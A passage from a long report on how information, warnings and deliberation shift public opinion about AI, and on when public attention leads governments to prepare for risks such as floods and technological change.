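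Battiston and colleagues argue that this helps to explain why politicians avoid AI, because talking about it seems to discourage voters from acting. A three-point drop in stated willingness is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The pessimistic speech, which is the one a campaigner for preparation would give, caused no drop. It strengthened people's wish for government action but didn't increase signatures.

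The test favored the speeches in one way, because participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue. Most voters who come across a politician's clip on their phone don't have to show that they understood it.

Showing people what AI can do may work differently from telling them what it will do. A payroll clerk who has watched a program run the payroll has less room for disbelief than one who has read an expert's forecast. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), in which workers watched videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive measures, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for classic redistribution.

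### Warnings of catastrophe

Texts about catastrophe have shifted support for policies more easily than texts about jobs, at least in one small project. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna, who posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups of readers. Each reader got an article about how advanced AI could lead to disaster if criminals or hostile governments misused it or people lost control of it. One article focused on the danger, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and a third began with fear and ended with hope.

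The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Nine percent of its readers rated the risk of extinction as extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. The fearful article increased support for a proposed six-month pause on some AI development more than the other two did.

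The results may differ from Menon and Zhang's because the studies asked about different policies. A new agency has no obvious cost for the person answering, and it would deal directly with the danger in the article. A basic income is expensive, and a reader can worry about automation without thinking a basic income is the right response. Johanna's analysis also suggested that people supported regulation more when they thought it would work and when they found the article credible, and readers found the fearful article less credible.

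These results are only suggestive. Johanna admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter on the forum also pointed out that the study used only one article for each emotion, so something else about the articles could explain the differences.

Hoes and Gilardi found in three experiments with more than 10,000 Americans and Britons that warnings of catastrophe don't distract people from AI's present harms. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about present threats such as discrimination, or about benefits. The catastrophe headlines increased fear of catastrophe, but even after reading them, people remained much more worried about present problems, including biased decisions and job losses, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

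A campaigner's warning about extinction is therefore unlikely to change which of the two worries people more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, adds that a finding about individual readers doesn't settle whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. A government office with a fixed budget may have to choose which of the two to address, even though a newspaper reader can worry about both.

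Reading longer texts can clearly shift people's views, though only on some questions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, for instance as a system that "thinks", changes readers' views. It made little or no difference among 718 readers. They also gave another 97 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI and checked that they understood them. Afterwards, this group viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and trusted safety testing less.

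Their views hardly changed on whether AI would replace human doctors, teachers and other experts, or on how responsible users and developers are when AI causes harm. Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, so the result is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison would be. Still, it suggests that people who come to think AI is bad for the world don't automatically change their other beliefs about it, and may still expect to see a human doctor in twenty years.

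Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed counterarguments with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent after it.

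The change was smaller than it sounds, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one, from 40–60 percent to 60–80. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 didn't change their estimate, 29 raised it and six lowered it. The mean rose by only about six points. In the first survey, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, so there were few people left to persuade, and the figure rose to 96 percent in the second. Agreeing with that statement is also much easier than putting AI ahead of health care on a list of two.

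The event had no control group, and about half of the roughly 180 people present don't appear in the matched results. Everyone had chosen to come to a talk about human extinction, and after an hour with the speaker, some may have given a higher number out of politeness. Other news probably doesn't explain the change, since so little time passed between the surveys.

Newcomers to the subject were more likely than experts to raise their estimates. Of 15 people who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. These numbers are tiny, but the pattern makes sense, because someone who has known an argument for years has already taken it into account. If it holds more widely, campaigners will achieve much more by reaching newcomers than by repeating the same case to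 people who already follow the subject.

### Making a distant risk feel near

Having people write about a risk happening to them is a more ambitious way to make it feel close than changing a date on a page. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program that asks for details of a person's life and uses them to begin a story about a possible future. The person then continues the story for about six minutes, with the program suggesting phrases.

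They tested it on two subjects other than AI. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the main group wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut grants for medical training. In the second, with 894 people, the main group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily routine. One comparison group read an expert's story on the same broad issue, and another used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

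The table gives the program's effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.54 would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to above about 70 percent of it, and an effect of 0.10 would move them to above about 54 percent.

| Effect of writing with the program | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling close to the risk, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
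| Feeling close to the risk, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

The program made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed policy attitudes much more on satellite security. Feeling close to a risk is evidently not enough to make people support a policy against it. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected the larger effect on satellite security because the subject divides Americans less. They also replaced two attitude questions with seven after the first experiment, so some of the difference may come from better measurement.

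As with satellite security, neither party has fully claimed AI as its issue. But nearly every American has heard of AI, and in both experiments people who knew less about the subject tended to change their views more. It is hard to guess which of these factors would matter more if someone ran the same test with a story about losing a job to AI.

A similar idea failed to change support for climate policy. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents descriptions of two possible climates in 2050, one after strong policies and one after weak ones. Some read a plain report. Others read AI-written letters in the voice of either a stranger living in 2050 or their own child, with the child's real name and location.

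Both kinds of letter increased empathy for future generations, but neither detectably changed support for a package of climate policies or the chance that a parent would donate a 50-cent bonus to a reforestation charity. The child's letter did no better than the stranger's. The letters also made the good future seem less likely, which may have weakened their effect.

This is one of the few experiments that included an unpleasant cost, because the package involved higher income tax. But the result is less clear-cut than it looks, because it shows only that the letters worked no better than a factual report, which may itself have had some effect. The analysis also excluded many parents because they hadn't read both scenarios. It kept 659 people from the report group but only 480 from the group with letters from their own child, and parents who finish an imaginary letter from their child may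 differ from parents who finish a report.

### Talking it over

Someone who reads an article gets one point of view and can't ask questions. In a deliberative forum, participants read material that sets out arguments on both sides, discuss it in small groups, and question experts who disagree with each other. They hear which trade-offs bother other people and have to defend their own view to someone who doesn't share it.

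The largest such forum on AI with published before-and-after figures took place in October 2023. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran it with Meta, which wanted views on how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals. They met by video on a platform that managed the queue of speakers and prompted quiet participants to talk. Another 1,108 people answered the before and after surveys without taking part in the forum.

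Participants became more favourable to AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent in the United States and from 65.8 to 74.6 percent in Spain, with gains of four to five points in Germany and Brazil. Participants also learned about some of its faults. Agreement that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in both Spain and the United States.

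These percentages are changes among the participants, before any comparison with the control group. Even that comparison isn't a clean experiment, because only 39 percent of the people invited to deliberate did so, while 74 percent of the control group completed the second survey. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be unusually open to them. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar tool also rose from about 60 to 71 percent between the surveys, so some of the shift toward warmer attitudes may have come from using these tools.

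A second forum gave similar results. About 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents in October 2024, with about 1,000 others as a control group. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that the share who saw benefits from AI rose sharply in several countries. In Turkey, the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70 to 84 percent.

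These forums give some reason to doubt that more public discussion of AI would make the public more alarmed, although supporters of such discussion sometimes assume it would. The evidence is limited because the forums discussed what chatbots and agents should be allowed to do for their users. A weekend on mass unemployment, with a labour economist and a laid-off translator on the panel, could well make participants more alarmed.

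Discussion seems to bring out conditions that yes-or-no survey questions miss. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a forum backed by Meta, Microsoft and other companies. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they were wary of using AI agents for medical and financial tasks but became open to it if users had safeguards, such as the right to approve an action before the agent took it.

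Citizens' assemblies go further and ask people to write the policies. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes how 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals over four days. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Both assemblies suggest that ordinary people can get from general unease to specific rules if they have time and help, though neither was designed as an experiment in persuasion.

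Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago have come closer to measuring the effect of taking part in a discussion. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people helped divide an AI safety budget between competing priorities. Each person joined one discussion directly, had an AI agent speak for them in another, and in a third version gave their views to a single AI system that decided alone. People changed their views in all three, but more when they argued for themselves than when an agent argued for them. All the other participants in these discussions were AI agents playing roles, so the result may not hold for discussions among people.

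Even if discussion works better than reading, it reaches few people. The 40 Snohomish County residents who spent weekends discussing AI may now have well-informed views on it, but the county's other voters didn't take part.

### What changes, and for how long

Across these experiments, information fairly often makes people more concerned, usually by a modest amount, and it can strengthen a general wish for the government to act. It seldom raises support for a particular measure to help workers. The specific policies that most clearly gain support are a regulator with no visible cost to the respondent and a pause that mostly burdens AI companies.

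The effect of persuasion on how highly people prioritize AI is largely unknown. The experiments measured worry, perceived risk and support, but unlike the polls, they didn't make people choose between AI and issues such as rent or health care. The closest measure of priority was willingness to sign a petition, which a gloomy speech about AI didn't increase.

Most of the researchers measured responses within minutes of the text or talk, when an effect should be largest. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people again about two months after their survey and found no remaining differences between the groups, either on whether politicians should intervene or on any specific policy. In the meantime, the United States had elected Donald Trump and the German government had collapsed, so participants had other political events to think about. With roughly 750 people per group,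 the second survey could have missed a remaining effect of two or three points, but it would probably have detected the original 6.7 points.

Governments need public support for much longer than the effect of a single message lasts. A country that takes three years to decide on a new unemployment scheme would need voters to stay interested throughout, and a message that wears off in two months covers only a small part of that time. Campaigns repeat their messages for this reason. People who hear a warning every week from several sources may respond differently from people who read it once in a paid survey, but these experiments can't settle whether they would.

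## When voters move governments to prepare

Political scientists disagree about whether governments need years of steady public support before they prepare for a problem. In some theories, a short burst of public attention is enough if someone has already drafted the law. In others, officials get more done when voters aren't paying attention. AI is a good test of these theories because most people worry about it but few consider it a high priority.

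### Attention that rises and fades

The American economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of how public attention comes and goes. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described a cycle of five stages:

1. Some experts or interest groups are alarmed about a problem, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that the government can solve the problem quickly.
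3. People realise that a solution would be expensive, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some get bored, and some feel threatened and suppress the thought.
5. Attention moves elsewhere, but the agencies and programmes that the government has set up usually survive.

Denial comes late in Downs's issue-attention cycle. People suppress thoughts about a problem only after they learn what they would have to sacrifice to solve it. Large majorities support regulating AI, but pollsters have rarely asked whether people would still support it if it required a personal sacrifice, so most respondents have not reached Downs's third stage, when the public recognizes what a solution would require. If Downs was right, some of that support will disappear when they reach it.

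Downs thought the cycle was most likely for problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are no longer exciting. Job losses from AI could easily fit the first two descriptions, since most workers might keep their jobs and enjoy cheaper services, but AI is still exciting.

Downs based his account on impressions of American politics rather than measurements. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested part of it against 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and these changes were most frequent when public concern was at its highest or just afterwards. In the areas where they could compare the two periods, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before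 it. Some of that increase may reflect the general growth of government, and an agency can survive while doing very little. Still, the finding supports Downs's point that a burst of public attention can have lasting effects.

Environmental policy is the clearest case. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* reports that Americans kept supporting environmental protection after they had largely stopped naming pollution as one of the country's biggest problems. In January 1996, 12 percent named air and water pollution among their top concerns, compared with 47 percent for crime, according to Resources' *Public opinion on the environment*. By then, the United States had had an Environmental Protection Agency for 25 years. AI also ranks low in polls, but the environment had its burst of attention first, and its low rank in 1996 partly reflected what the government had already done.

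### Windows and bursts

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation of why so much public attention leads to no new policy. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) describe his account in *Multiple streams analysis*, a new policy requires three things at once: people are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal exists, and politicians have both a motive and an opportunity to adopt it. Kingdon called such a moment a window of opportunity, and most windows close before anyone uses them.

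Attention can shift in days, but a workable proposal takes far longer to develop. Specialists circulate drafts, hold hearings and trim the costs until the idea is technically feasible and acceptable to the people who would have to pass it. Advocates therefore tend to prepare a proposal first and then wait for a problem to attach it to. Politicians may also stop paying attention to a problem unless they know a solution exists.

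California's flood-control bonds show how voters can move a government to prepare. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) recount that in January 2005 experts called the flood risk in the state's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", with little result. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, and Californians saw on television what happens when levees fail. The next year, though they had learned nothing new about their own levees, 64 percent of California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. Support reached 67 percent in Los Angeles County, which most of the planned work would not directly protect.

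Katrina was a focusing event for California, and many people who worry about AI hope that an accident will have the same effect. But Kingdon thought that even a major event may not hold attention on a crowded agenda unless it reinforces a problem "already in the back of people's minds". Worry about AI is widespread but shallow, and that might be enough. An AI accident would confirm something most Americans already half expect, so it would probably hold their attention longer than an accident with a technology they had never thought about.

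People would still have to agree on what the event meant. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis point out that Kingdon's framework is meant for problems that people can think about in more than one way. If a bank dismissed 20,000 clerks, one politician could blame AI, another foreign competition and a third high interest rates, and each would propose a different bill.

One count found 311 substantial applications of Kingdon's framework between 2000 and 2014. But Cairney and Zahariadis ask whether its flexibility makes its main parts too hard to define and measure. It is much easier to identify a policy window after a law has passed than to say in advance that one is open.

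*Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, looks at policy over decades. It argues that most policies barely change for long periods because a small group of agencies, legislators and interest groups controls them. A favourable public image of the policy helps that group dismiss critics as uninformed. Occasionally the image changes or a rival institution takes up the issue, and policy changes a great deal at once.

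Bursts happen partly because people imitate each other and partly because nobody can attend to every side of a complicated question. When Congress debated permanent normal trade relations with China in 2000, members could treat it as a matter of labour standards, human rights or nuclear proliferation, among other things. A member could change her vote without changing her mind about any of these, by giving one of them more weight.

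This is the most encouraging theory for people who want governments to prepare for AI. Most voters already expect job losses and distrust reassurance, so they could come to demand action just by giving more weight to beliefs they already hold. AI's low rank is therefore weak evidence of how it would rank after a burst. The change might also begin outside the national legislature. The American tobacco settlement, which cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars, came mostly from legal theories promoted by Mississippi's attorney general. But Baumgartner and Jones can't say when a burst will come, and a burst could as easily favour faster AI development if people came to see AI mainly as a race with China.

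### The public as a thermostat

Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. The model in Wlezien (1995), *The Public as Thermostat*, comes down to a subtraction:

*R* = *P*\* − *P*.

*P*\* is the amount of policy the public wants, *P* is the amount it already has, and *R* is how much more it asks for. If the residents of the river town want ten kilometres of levee and have four, they will ask for six more. If the council then builds three, they will ask for only three more, although they still want ten in total.

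Most polls on AI regulation measure *R*, the gap between how much regulation people want and how much they think there is. When 74 percent of Americans say the government isn't doing enough, we learn that they want more regulation, but not how much more. If Congress passed a prominent AI law, that share would probably fall because the public would have got some of what it wanted. Opponents could still call the fall a backlash, and politicians could conclude that voters had lost interest.

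Public opinion works like a thermostat only if people have a fair idea of what the government is doing. A law with an impressive title and no enforcement could ease public pressure without reducing the danger, and voters might stay dissatisfied even after an effective but obscure rule had reduced it. Wlezien studied public preferences about spending, and governments record spending in dollars every year. AI policy has no comparable yearly figure, so his model is more useful for interpreting polls on AI than for predicting what Congress will do.

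### When nobody is watching

Pepper Culpepper studied how companies influenced the rules on corporate control, including hostile takeovers, in Europe and Japan. He found that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (Culpepper 2012, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*). Salience here again means how high an issue ranks among others rather than how much people worry about it, so AI has low salience even though half of Americans are more concerned than excited about it.

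*Quiet politics* (2011), a summary of Culpepper's book, says that when few voters are watching, managers' best tools are strong lobbying and the deference of legislators and reporters to managers' expertise. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* adds that governments often need companies' knowledge to understand technical matters. This fits AI because the companies that build the most capable models know most about them. If Culpepper is right, a public that broadly wants regulation may get a law, but companies will strongly influence the definitions, thresholds and exemptions that decide whom it affects.

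Business influence depends on companies wanting roughly the same thing, and AI developers, publishers, insurers and employers don't. It also depends on who has the expertise. A medicines regulator that understands drug trials better than the manufacturers do can use quiet politics to its advantage, and the manufacturers may then be the ones who appeal to the public. An AI regulator with enough engineers might have the same advantage.

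Alan Jacobs's *Governing for the Long Term* (2011) compares pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States to explain why elected governments sometimes accept costs now for benefits that arrive years later. Jacobs concluded that governments make such investments when leaders feel safe enough about the next election to impose the costs, believe the investment will bring the expected benefits, and have political institutions that let them overcome organised groups that would rather not pay. In the late 1990s, for example, Canadian governments agreed to raise pension contributions from about 6 to 9.9 percent of covered earnings over several years, and to invest the surplus for future pensioners.

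Low public attention makes leaders electorally safer, because fewer voters notice the cost, but it does not weaken organised groups, which closely follow policies that affect them. Of these conditions, the hardest to meet for AI is probably the belief that the investment will bring the intended benefits. Canadian ministers knew fairly precisely how many people would retire in 2030, while finance ministers today hear credible forecasts for transformative AI that are decades apart.

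### Relief, prevention and votes

Healy and Malhotra measured whether voters reward governments for preparing. For nearly every US county, they combined results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of federal spending and of damage from floods, storms, fires and earthquakes. The spending covered relief after disasters, such as compensation for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood barriers, training for firefighters and plans for hurricanes.

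Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself at other elections, because counties differ in wealth, politics and weather, and a simple comparison between them would be misleading. They also adjusted for changes that affected the whole country. This let them test whether the president's party did better than usual in a county that had received more money than usual in the previous three years.

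More relief spending brought more votes. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending brought no detectable gain. Its estimated effect was slightly below zero, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect as large as that of relief spending.

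Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much damage preparedness spending had prevented. A 1 percent increase in spending, about $6.7 million, was associated with a 0.105 percent fall in damage over the next four-year election cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Flood barriers keep working after four years, but they wear out, and a dollar saved later is worth less than a dollar now. Healy and Malhotra therefore valued the savings in each cycle at about a third less than in the one before. The savings add up to about $15 for each dollar spent.

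That number is uncertain. The usual margin of error on the damage estimate gives a range of about $1.60 to $13 saved per dollar in the first cycle. (An earlier draft by Healy, quoted in *Disaster Bias*, put it at $8.30.) The figures are also averages for past projects, and a sensible government does the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would save less. Even the low end of that range would more than repay the money. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

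### Why prevention wins so few votes

Some arithmetic helps explain the result. Suppose a town spends $10 million on a programme that would prevent $100 million of damage in a disaster, and that the disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening each year. The programme saves $5 million in an average year, so on average it pays for itself in two. But the chance of at least one disaster within three years is only

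1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14.

A mayor who faces re-election after three years therefore has an 86 percent chance of having spent public money with no visible benefit to show voters. The programme must run for 14 years before a disaster is more likely than not to have tested it. Even then, the mayor's successor may get little credit, because floods that a levee prevents get little news coverage.

Timing isn't the whole explanation. Healy and Malhotra found that preparedness projects started and finished within one presidential term won no more votes than longer ones, and that large projects did no better than small ones. Relief spending won votes when it was paid directly to people, but not when it was spent collectively, such as on grants for clearing debris. Voters may therefore have been rewarding cheques rather than relief as such. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went directly to individuals,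 which is too little to show whether voters would also reward direct payments for prevention.

Healy and Malhotra called these voters myopic, which may be unfair. Researchers used to ask mainly whether voters were informed enough, but now they often ask whether voters are rational enough (Ashworth 2023, *Learning about Voter Rationality*). Rewarding relief can be reasonable, because after a flood voters can see whether help arrived and learn something about the government's competence. Before a flood, it is hard for them to tell a necessary levee from a political favour to a builder. Cautious voters might therefore reward only what they can check, which would still leave the town with too few levees.

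The study has other limits. The government sent more relief to counties that had already supported the president's party, which makes it harder to tell whether relief won votes, although Healy and Malhotra adjusted for earlier votes. They studied how federal spending affected presidential elections, so they could not show whether a mayor gains votes by building a local levee. Relief doesn't guarantee votes. The federal government provided more than $94.8 billion after Katrina, but the Republicans lost heavily in 2006 and 2008, perhaps because voters remembered the chaotic first days better than the money.

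Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, studied attitudes rather than votes and found much less hostility to prevention. They asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief, and the median respondent gave about 48 percent to preparation. Between 1985 and 2010, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness. The public seems willing to fund prevention when asked directly, but doesn't think about it when voting.

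Bechtel and Mannino found that respondents who had lived through disasters were no keener on preparation than others, whether experience was measured by people's own reports or by records of damage in their counties. Patience was a better predictor of support, and information about results also increased it. A random third of respondents read that preparation greatly reduces damage, and that earlier investment could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They gave about $5 million more to preparation than the control group's $44 million. That is a modest effect for such a dramatic example, and nobody could give a comparable figure for preparing for AI.

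People also support long-term policies less when they doubt the officials who would carry them out, as Jacobs and Scott Matthews show in work cited by Bechtel and Mannino. Two-thirds of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, so persuading them that AI is dangerous might not be enough to win their support for an expensive programme.

### How quickly people forget

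Voters' gratitude for disaster relief can last several years. In August 2002, a few weeks before a federal election, the river Elbe flooded parts of Germany, and Gerhard Schröder's government responded with a large aid programme. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller, in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (2011), estimated that the response raised the vote for Schröder's Social Democrats by about seven percentage points in affected areas. About a quarter of that gain remained at the 2005 election, and none remained in 2009. Many prevention projects take longer than three years to build, so even this partial gratitude could fade before they are finished.

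Private decisions follow a similar pattern. Justin Gallagher, in *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), tracked flood insurance in American communities and found that purchases jumped in the year after a flood, then gradually returned to their earlier level. Purchases also rose, by about a third as much, in communities that had not flooded but were in the same television market. Most of these households faced no greater risk of flooding than before, but they bought insurance while the danger was on their minds and later let it lapse. Purely political explanations of weak preparation are less convincing given that people also neglect to protect themselves.

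Attention faded quickly in New Orleans too. Healy and Malhotra report that in late 2006, 30 percent of residents put repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent named flood protection as their top concern. Some of the repairs had been made by then. The questions also differed, since the first allowed two answers and the second apparently only one, but differences in wording are unlikely to explain the whole fall.

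Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965 and prompted the federal government to begin a larger programme of flood protection, which it planned to complete by 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and Katrina arrived in 2005. Betsy was a very clear warning, and forty years was enough time for even a slow government to act on it, but public attention didn't last long enough to get the project finished.

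If AI follows this pattern, an accident could produce a law within months, but a programme that takes ten years to build would need some other protection against voters' fading interest. The comparison with floods may also be too optimistic. Floods return, so a town that prepares badly for one can do better before the next. If AI transforms the economy only once, it may not get everyone's attention until the disruption is already happening.

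### How well officials read voters

All this assumes that politicians know what voters want. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron, in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), found that they often don't. In surveys from 2012 and 2014, 3,765 American politicians estimated opinion in their districts on nine issues. State politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans most of all. One likely reason is that Republican citizens contacted their representatives more often, so politicians heard from an unrepresentative group.

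Contact from AI companies and campaigners could distort legislators' perception of voters' views on AI in the same way, since these groups write to legislators far more often than the average worried worker does. Nobody appears to have tested this. The nearest evidence is a spring 2026 Punchbowl News survey of senior congressional staff, in which 7 percent of Democratic and 5 percent of Republican staff put AI or data centres among voters' top three issues, while 93 percent of all staff surveyed chose inflation and the cost of living.

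These staff members seem to have judged voters' priorities correctly. AI does rank low, so a fully informed adviser would have left it out of the top three. But the question covered only how voters rank issues. A legislator also needs to know that most voters want more regulation and, though this is harder to know, how they would react if AI caused a crisis. An adviser who is right about the ranking could still be badly wrong about both. She could also know all of this and still rationally decide that her boss will lose few votes over AI this November.

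There is better evidence on what officials themselves think, at least for local government. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 a year later. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall impact up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent.

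Officials moved further in a single year than most messages have moved voters in experiments. ChatGPT is the obvious candidate for the cause, although Hatz and colleagues can't rule out others. It had caused no deaths or job losses when it launched, so an impressive product may be able to act as a focusing event without a disaster.

These officials had changed their minds, but they still weren't ready to act. Fifty-two percent felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30 percent felt adequately informed, and 57 percent thought their local government was unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years. As for remedies, 76 percent thought retraining would be beneficial, while 58 percent disagreed that a universal basic income would be. More public concern about AI would not necessarily change either view.

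### When low attention helps

Preparation can happen without much public attention. Engineers and officials did much of the work on the Year 2000 computer problem and on the ozone layer while most voters didn't follow the details. Whether preparation happens depends on who would pay, whether the work needs a new law, and whether anyone powerful objects. The four kinds of preparation governments might undertake for AI differ on all three.

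| Preparation | Who pays or objects | Likely effect of low attention |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans for accidents and attacks | Small public budgets, few opponents | Officials are free to act, but nobody rewards them |
| Safety testing before release | A few AI companies | Companies shape the rules, unless the regulator has its own experts |
| Support for displaced workers | Taxpayers or companies, for years | Little happens, because legislators must agree on the cost |
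| Limits on development | AI companies and their investors | Almost nothing happens without a burst of attention |

The case for leaving matters to experts is strongest for emergency planning. A ministry can run exercises and hire specialists within its existing budget, and a public debate might only slow it down. The case is weakest for limits on what the world's richest companies may build. It is hard to imagine a government imposing those limits when few voters would notice if it didn't, and Culpepper's evidence applies most directly to this kind of decision.

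Support for displaced workers is a less obvious case. It costs enough to need public backing, but it also involves payments to individuals, which voters in Healy and Malhotra's data rewarded after the damage was done. A government could therefore expect to win more votes by sending cheques to unemployed clerks than by setting up the payment system beforehand. At best, a minister might have officials design the system quietly and present it to the public when the layoffs start, which is roughly what Kingdon's advocates do with their proposals.

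Public attention can also harm preparation by directing it at the wrong danger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States invested heavily in preventing further attacks on passenger jets, and Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters may have encouraged the government to overinvest. Meanwhile, federal spending on preparing for natural disasters, excluding firefighting grants, fell from $1.59 per person before the 2000 election to 53 cents before the next one. If the first widely noticed AI disaster were a cyberattack, funding for unemployment schemes could fall similarly.

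Programmes that begin with little public attention can end the same way. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency's Project Impact gave 57 American communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses and leaders. Participants valued the programme, and the Democratic vote held up slightly better in participating counties in 2000, though other differences between the counties could explain that. The Bush administration cancelled Project Impact in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where the programme later received some of the credit for limiting the damage.

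## How publics came to accept or resist earlier technologies

A new technology, unlike a flood, has benefits and supporters as well as dangers. People who worry about it may want to stop it, to use it under rules, or to have some protection from its effects. A government that misreads which of these they want can prepare for the wrong thing.

### What makes a risk acceptable

The American psychologist Paul Slovic studied why people fear some technologies much more than others. His *Perception of risk* (1987) summarises surveys in which groups of Americans ranked 30 activities and technologies by how risky they seemed. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, as did college students, while risk experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked medical X-rays seventh, and the League members ranked them 22nd.

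The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each item caused in a year, but lay people's rankings didn't. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item on the list even though they thought it killed the fewest people in an average year, so ignorance of the death toll doesn't explain the difference. Nuclear power was unfamiliar to them, and they dreaded it because they couldn't control it or choose whether to run the risk, and because a single accident might kill a great many people. The samples were small, with only 15 experts, but later surveys in several countries found similar patterns.

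Citing a technology's average death toll is a poor reply to someone who is worried about its worst year. Likewise, a voter who fears an AI catastrophe learns little from hearing that AI has killed hardly anyone so far.

*The perception gap* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2012) lists trust in the people who manage a technology and appreciation of its direct personal benefits as two other influences on whether people accept a risk. A patient who gets an X-ray at her own hospital learns whether her wrist is broken. A family living beside a reactor gets the same electricity as one two hundred miles away, but has more to fear from an accident. People tend to object more when they bear the danger and somebody else gets the benefit.

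By these standards, people could easily accept one use of AI and reject another. Using a chatbot is voluntary, familiar and often helpful, but a clerk who loses her job to one has no choice and may get nothing in return.

### Machine-breaking in England

The original Luddites worked with machines every day, although "Luddite" now means someone who hates new technology. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) describes them as mostly skilled textile workers, active in the English Midlands and north from 1811. The Nottinghamshire knitters' first targets were stocking frames, which had been in use for about two hundred years.

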